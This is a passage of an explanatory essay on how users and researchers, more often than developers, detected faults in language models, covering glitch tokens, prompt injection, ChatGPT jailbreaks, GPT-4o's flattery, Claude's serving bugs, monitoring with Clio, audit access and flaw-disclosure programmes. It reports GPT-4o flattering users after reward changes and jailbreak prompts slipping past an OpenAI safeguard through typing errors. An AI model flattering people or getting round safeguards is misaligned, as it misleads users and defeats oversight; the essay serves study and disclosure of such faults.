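| Share of attempts that fail | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 16% | 18 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.25% | 1,197 |

The same arithmetic limits what a failed replication can prove. A journalist who gets 300 normal translations can say that the word fails less than about 1% of the time, at least on that day and in that version.

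A control should differ from the test in only one respect. For a suspicious word, the control could be an equally rare word in the same sentence. For a filter, it is the same question sent through the API. Someone who claims that a model has become worse needs the old version for comparison, or answers saved from before the change. Most users start saving answers only after they become suspicious, which is too late. Running a small fixed set of questions every week would solve this with little effort.

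Even a careful tester cannot reproduce some serving faults, because the next attempt goes to a different machine and works. The most useful thing a user can supply then is the failed conversation. While investigating Codex, OpenAI rebuilt the tool's feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the hardware that produced it, and the team was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

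## What outsiders detected that internal teams missed

Users have repeatedly been the first to report a fault, despite having less information than the developer's staff. That doesn't always mean the internal team missed it. OpenAI had a private report of prompt injection four months before the public heard of it, and its testers felt uneasy about the flattering version of GPT-4o before any user saw it.

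### The cases side by side

For each case, the table gives the earliest person on record, which leaves out anyone who noticed the fault and kept quiet.

| Case | First on record to notice | Access used | What the developer already knew | Who explained it | Time to a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glitch tokens in GPT-3 and ChatGPT, 2021–23 | Scherlis (odd tokens); Rumbelow and Watkins (failures) | Open weights, then the API | Unknown; one employee probably knew of a token by February 2023 | Outsiders, using GPT-2 and GPT-J | ChatGPT: 9 days after publication, perhaps through a change of model; GPT-3: no known fix |
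| Prompt injection, 2022 | Preamble in private, Goodside in public | API | Preamble's report | Outsiders | No general fix |
| ChatGPT jailbreaks, 2022–23 | Users | Chat page | That some harmful requests would succeed | Outsiders, in part | About 10 months for widely shared prompts |
| ChatGPT's gibberish, February 2024 | Users | Chat page | Nothing on record | OpenAI | Under 8 hours |
| Spam in GPT-4o's vocabulary, May 2024 | Tianle Cai | Public vocabulary file | Unknown | Outsiders, in part | None; OpenAI's 2025 open models extend the same vocabulary |
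| The blocked name "David Mayer", November 2024 | A Reddit user | Chat page, then the API | That the filter existed, apparently not that it caught this name | Outsiders inferred a filter; OpenAI confirmed a mistake | About a week |
| Flattery in GPT-4o, April 2025 | OpenAI's testers | Unreleased model | That the model felt slightly off | OpenAI | 5 days |
| Serving faults in Claude, August–September 2025 | Users | Chat page, Claude Code, API | A related fault from December 2024 | Anthropic | Misrouted requests: 30 days, and 44 until the fix reached every service; the other two bugs: 8 to 18 days |
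| Slow programs in Codex, 2025–26 | johnzfitch | Public source code | Nothing on record | johnzfitch | 1 day after the report, 100 days after the fault appeared |
| Goblins, 2025–26 | Users (the tone); an OpenAI researcher (the words) | Chat page; own use | The rise in both words, from November 2025 | OpenAI | Still present in GPT-5.5, about five months later |
| Quality of Claude Code, March–April 2026 | Users | Claude Code | That it had lowered the default effort | Anthropic | 4 to 34 days |

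Outsiders were the first to detect ten of the eleven anomalies in the table, though they share credit for the goblin anomaly with an OpenAI researcher. They could explain a fault when its cause was in something public, such as GPT-2's weights or Codex's source code, or when the API let them compare the model with the chat product. When finding the cause required access to training records or the company's servers, only the developer could do it.

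Repair times depend mostly on the kind of fault. Restoring an older version of a model takes about a day, but nobody knows how to make a language model reliably ignore instructions in the text it reads.

### Why internal teams miss faults

Most of the cases fit more than one of the five explanations below, and some explanations are weaker than they look.

#### Nobody asked the question

Testing whether GPT-3 can repeat every token in its vocabulary takes 50,257 short prompts, one per token. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI had tried this before the two SERI-MATS fellows did, and Scherlis, who already had a list of suspicious tokens, hadn't either. Money can't have been the obstacle, since Waligóra's later search of a vocabulary about twice that size cost $24.39.

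Outsiders are as likely as staff to overlook a question, but there are many more of them, and they have unrelated purposes. The fellows came across the tokens while working on something else. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in *Clio* (2024) that benchmarks and planned attacks before release "can only test for issues we think to look for".

This explanation doesn't cover problems that were already known. GPT-4o had a new set of glitch tokens when it came out fifteen months after the fellows' post. In April 2025, OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk.

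#### The fault was too rare for the tests

Tests are tiny compared with use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, and the traffic of deployed models at billions of queries a day. If a fault appears in a share *r* of responses, the chance that *N* test samples include at least one instance is

1 − (1 − r)ᴺ

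For a generous test of 20,000 samples and a service that gives 100 million responses a day, the figures are:

| Share of responses with the fault | Chance that the test includes one | Instances per day in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 86% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 18% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2% | 100 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.02% | 1 |

The assumed daily volume is conservative, since OpenAI reported 500 million weekly ChatGPT users in April 2025. A team would need about 3 million samples for a 95% chance of seeing the one-in-a-million fault, and would then have to recognise it.

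Users produce 100 instances of that fault every day, but most of these go no further. Suppose that one affected user in five notices something wrong, one in fifty of those reports it, and one report in ten has enough detail for an engineer to believe it. That gives

100 × 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.04 believed reports a day

or one every 25 days. The shares are invented, but any plausible values shrink the number quickly. The reports also arrive among complaints about ordinary bad answers. If one response in 10,000 leads to such a complaint, the company receives 10,000 of them a day, against two reports of the real fault every five days.

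How easily outsiders detect a fault depends heavily on the kind of fault. Nearly everyone notices a page of invented words. A blocked name fails every time, so anyone who doubts the report can check it in a minute. Many people don't notice flattery, and when a request goes to the wrong server, the slightly worse answer looks like bad luck.

Developers can partly make up for small tests. Jones and his co-authors, most of them at Anthropic, estimate how likely each test query is to produce a harmful answer, instead of recording only whether it did so once. A query that the model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 passes an ordinary test, but here it scores 0.0001. Let Q(n) be the score that only one query in *n* reaches. For large *n* they find that

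−log Q(n) = C n⁻ᵏ

where *C* and *k* are constants that they fit to the ten highest-scoring test queries.

Suppose one test query in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance. If Q is the chance for the most dangerous of *n* queries, −log₁₀ Q falls by a third, from 6 to 4, as *n* grows from 100 to 1,000. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase, it should reach 2.67 at 10,000 queries and 1.78 at 100,000. The most dangerous of 100,000 queries would then produce a harmful answer about 1.7% of the time, although a test of 1,000 queries would probably have produced none.

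Jones and colleagues tested this on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast the risk at 90,000 queries from only 900, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value. But the method needs a definition of the bad behaviour in advance, so it can't detect the unusual use of a word that nobody has thought of counting. It also assumes that users send the same kinds of query as testers.

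Rarity explains only some of the cases that internal teams missed. Ordinary users seldom type glitch tokens, but the tokens almost always cause a failure when they do, so testing every token in the vocabulary quickly finds them. The flattery in GPT-4o was not rare. The first bug in Claude affected 0.8% of requests from the start, so a benchmark run on the live service would almost certainly have included affected requests, though the score would not have visibly dropped. Rarity better explains the Codex bug that switched languages, which occurred in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

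Very rare faults may also be missing from the table because they produce too few reports. One believed report every 25 days doesn't attract journalists, and a single screenshot, like the one of a bad Serbian translation in October 2026, leaves people unsure whether there was a fault.

#### The measures favoured the fault

Testing OpenAI's April 2025 update on more people would not have helped, because the A/B test used the wrong measure. It counted the kind of user ratings that the company had just trained on, so ten times as many users would only have shown the same preference more precisely.

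Averages can also hide a minority's objections. Suppose 55% of users prefer the flattering version and 5% find it alarming. The test favours the new version, while the people who object complain online. Among 500 million weekly users, that 5% would be 25 million people. Public complaints can reveal that some people strongly dislike a fault, though they are a poor way to estimate how common it is.

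The goblins also came from a badly chosen reward, but that didn't make them harder to detect. OpenAI could have counted the words in its logs at any time, and did so as soon as somebody suggested it. In Claude's case, the faults didn't improve its scores on any measure. Anthropic blamed its reliance on "noisy evaluations", which were too imprecise to distinguish a working system from a broken one.

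#### The fault lay outside what the team tested

Developers mostly test models rather than the products people use, which helps explain more of the cases than any other factor. The filter for names existed only in ChatGPT. Particular chip configurations produced the gibberish. OpenAI's tests of Codex favoured short conversations and simple setups, and many of Anthropic's staff weren't using the public version of Claude Code. Prompt injection requires an application written by someone else that contains text from a third party.

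People outside OpenAI also detected GPT-4o's flattery, which internal teams had missed. OpenAI's safety tests focused mostly on malicious users, and the people the model flattered had no bad intentions.

Closing this gap completely would be expensive. Claude runs on three kinds of chip and reaches customers through Anthropic's own service, Amazon's and Google's. With six models and two context window sizes, there may be up to 3 × 3 × 6 × 2 = 108 combinations, and a change to any part of the system can affect several of them. Users try every existing combination every day. OpenAI and Anthropic now accept that they depend on this use. After the rollback, OpenAI wrote that real-world use helps it spot subtle changes in tone, and Anthropic wrote that it needs "continuous signal from users".

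#### The developer knew and had not published

In some cases the internal team already knew about the fault. When the public learned that Claude's software sometimes dropped the most likely token, Anthropic's engineers had known for nine months. OpenAI explained its model's frequent mentions of goblins five months after it had measured their rise, and after media attention, according to Futurism's *Creature Feature*. The article also cites Nik Pash, a member of the Codex team, who confirmed that the model's habit of mentioning goblins was one reason for banning them in Codex.

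Companies have good reasons not to announce every small bug, but they can also know about a problem without understanding its importance. Prompt injection still worked four months after Preamble reported it by e-mail, and GPT-4o's testers had no measurements to weigh against the good A/B results.

### What developers can see and the public cannot

Outsiders cannot see how often a fault occurs or, in most cases, what causes it. Developers have the logs, and once they know what to look for, they can answer in days a question no user could settle. When a Hacker News user asked other readers to search their chat histories for "goblin", OpenAI had already done this for all of ChatGPT. Developers can also test models before release, which is how OpenAI's staff found the goblins in GPT-5.5 before customers did.

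Searching logs without knowing what to look for is harder. Anthropic built a system called Clio for this purpose, and Tamkin and his co-authors describe how it works:

1. A language model reads each conversation and notes attributes such as its topic, leaving out private details.
2. A program turns the notes into embeddings and groups similar ones with k-means, the clustering method that the SERI-MATS fellows used on tokens.
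3. The model writes a title and a summary for each group, and Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy.
4. Staff browse the groups on a map, where they can colour them by size, growth or the share of refusals.

On a set of 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio reproduced the true mix of topics with 94% accuracy. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that rate, 100 million would cost about $49,000, which a large developer can afford.

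Clio found things that no outsider could have found. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each conversation was harmless alone, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts. Clio also found mistakes in Anthropic's own safety classifiers, which had flagged CVs and Dungeons & Dragons characters' combat statistics as harmful.

Tamkin and colleagues state, however, that Clio is not useful for identifying rare behaviours, because it finds only patterns that many conversations share. A one-in-a-million fault would appear about once in a million answers, and a single conversation can't form a group. Ordinary runs also discard groups with too few accounts, to protect privacy. Clio could also miss a common verbal habit, because it usually groups conversations by subject and a stray "goblin" can turn up under any subject. Staff would have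 to ask the model to note odd words, so they would again need to think of looking for them first.

Anthropic was already using Clio in the autumn of 2024, before Claude's serving faults began in August 2025. In its account of those faults, Anthropic credits users' reports and doesn't mention Clio.

#### Why the public record misleads

The public rarely learns of anomalies that developers catch before release, so public cases are a poor guide to whether developers or outsiders find more. Suppose a model has 100 faults and its developer catches 90 before release. Of the remaining ten, outsiders publicise six, the developer quietly repairs three, and nobody finds the last. The public record would then contain only the six faults found by outsiders, although the developer found 93. These figures are hypothetical, and no developer has published the real ones.

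The record also omits some of the outsiders' work. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, many researchers don't report the flaws they find, or tell only one of the developers affected, because they lack legal protection and a proper place to send reports. Others have signed agreements not to publish. The eleven cases are good evidence of how faults get past internal teams, but not of how often they do.

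### Whether auditors need more than black-box access

An audit, a structured examination by someone outside the company, can catch faults that a developer's own tests miss. Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit requires more than black-box access, which limits the tester to the model's inputs and outputs. With that access, a tester can show that a failure exists but can't show that none exists. The results also depend on which questions the tester chose, and a developer who knows the questions can train the model to pass them. Finding a clear failure also gives little indication of how to repair it. Training the model on the bad examples may suppress them without removing the cause.

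An auditor who has a model's weights can use its gradients to search for inputs that no person would type, including strings that look like nonsense. Casper and colleagues point out that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from searches on open models. Similarly, the fellows had found odd strings in GPT-J's embeddings and then tried them on ChatGPT.

The same paper argues for "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to documentation, training data, details of deployment and the results of the developer's own tests. This access would have been more useful than the weights for the two changes of tone. An auditor who learned in April 2025 that OpenAI had added users' ratings to the reward, and that its testers felt uneasy, would have known what to test.

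Casper and colleagues use sycophancy to show what access to a model's weights can add to an audit. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model changes its answers to suit conservative or liberal users. If a classifier can't tell from the model's internal values which kind of user it is answering, the model can hardly be adapting to them. The reasoning holds, but few models would pass this test, because a capable model almost certainly registers a political view that the user has stated. The test also wouldn't rule out flattery like GPT-4o's, which doesn't require knowing the user's politics.

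Claude's serving faults show the limits of examining weights more clearly. The model's parameters were sound, so an auditor examining a copy on another machine would have found nothing wrong. Finding the faults required queries to the live service or records of how Anthropic ran it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit, partly because it gives evidence about the specific system in use. Black-box access is also less risky for the developer than stronger access and works for any kind of model. The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Casper and colleagues also value queries, but they object to audits that rely on queries alone, which may give the public more confidence than the evidence justifies.

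Developers object that auditors might leak their models or trade secrets. Google went further when it lobbied the European Union in 2021, claiming that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated and describe ways to limit leaks:

- An API can run an auditor's program on the model without letting the parameters leave the company's servers.
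- An auditor can develop tests on a mock version of the model, and the developer can then run them on the real one.
- An auditor can work on the developer's premises, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear sites.
- Contracts and conflict-of-interest rules can bind auditors, as they do in finance.

A harder objection is that OpenAI had every kind of access and still released the flattering GPT-4o. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that access is necessary but not sufficient. In most of the eleven cases, outsiders asked a question nobody had asked or used the product in a way nobody had tested. An auditor with full access may do neither if they work through the developer's own list of risks.

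### Getting a report to the developer

Nearly everyone in the table found a fault without conducting an audit, and then needed somewhere to report it. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes a proposal by Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, and colleagues at Stanford and other institutions. They argue that in-house teams and approved contractors can't cover the range of real use, and that many flaws appear only once millions of people use a system. Reports of these flaws tend to get lost in a company's inbox or end up on social media, and neither ensures a repair.

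MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* describes a proposal by more than 30 researchers. The proposal includes a standard report form with rules of good faith, protection for people who follow them, and a Disclosure Coordination Center. The center would pass each report to every affected company and keep a public record of what the companies did about it.

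Longpre's group had already argued for this protection in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). A legal safe harbour would shield researchers who follow the established rules for disclosing security faults, and a technical one would stop companies from closing researchers' accounts. Most importantly, the company must not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith, as Meta's and Anthropic's rules allowed at the time. According to a post with the same title, the legal protection would cover only researchers who could later justify their conduct in court.

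None of the people in the table is known to have hesitated for legal reasons, but anyone who stayed silent for those reasons would not be in it. Whether a coordination centre would help depends on the fault. Prompt injection affects every company whose models read untrusted text, and Tang and his co-authors had to notify nine providers about glitch tokens. The name filter and the goblins each involved only one company, which could have used a better description of the fault but did not need a coordination centre.

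#### What developers had adopted by 2026

Developers had adopted little of this by August 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Both authors campaign for outside disclosure, so their judgements need some caution, but they quote the companies' rules, which anyone can check. Their survey covers only jailbreaks:

| Developer | Where an outsider can report a jailbreak | Conditions |
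|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty programme, mainly for weapons of mass destruction | The company must accept the researcher; a non-disclosure agreement covers all findings |
| Anthropic | Bounty programme on the same subjects | The same, and the agreement covers even repaired faults |
| Anthropic | Separate programme for cyberattack jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Open to anyone, without an agreement or payment; publication once both sides settle the date |
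| Google | Feedback button and a legal complaint form | No promise of action |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | An e-mail address | Barton-Cooper's report of October 2025 received only an automatic reply |
| Meta | Its disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks | – |

Anthropic's open programme comes closest to the proposal. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute it to outside pressure, because it followed the US government's reported suspension of access to Fable 5 over the model's cyber capabilities.

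Google says it excludes jailbreaks because repairing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. ChatGPT's history gives each side some support. OpenAI's November 2023 safeguard stopped most of the well-known prompts, but typing errors then got many of them through again. A lasting repair may well take years, but a company can use the reports in the meantime.

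Non-disclosure agreements have a better justification, because a jailbreak for chemical weapons is dangerous until the company fixes the vulnerability. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this. They want the agreements to cover the prompts and harmful answers, but to let researchers describe their work in general terms after the fix. They also suspect that some companies leave reports unanswered because a written record of a known risk could be used against them in a lawsuit. Legal scholars have warned of that incentive, but there is no direct evidence that it explains any particular company's silence.

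None of the routes in the table is meant for a token that a model can't repeat, a change of tone or a server that returns bad answers. Users can still report these through feedback buttons, forums and social media. FLARE-AI, a tool that Longpre and others released in July 2026, accepts reports of any kind of flaw. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) explain that a reporter has to fill in only six fields, with up to 30 available, and can prepare one report for several developers and incident databases. They had compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that these collected different information and didn't share it with one another. They consulted companies including Anthropic and Google. At its release, the tool was a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations.
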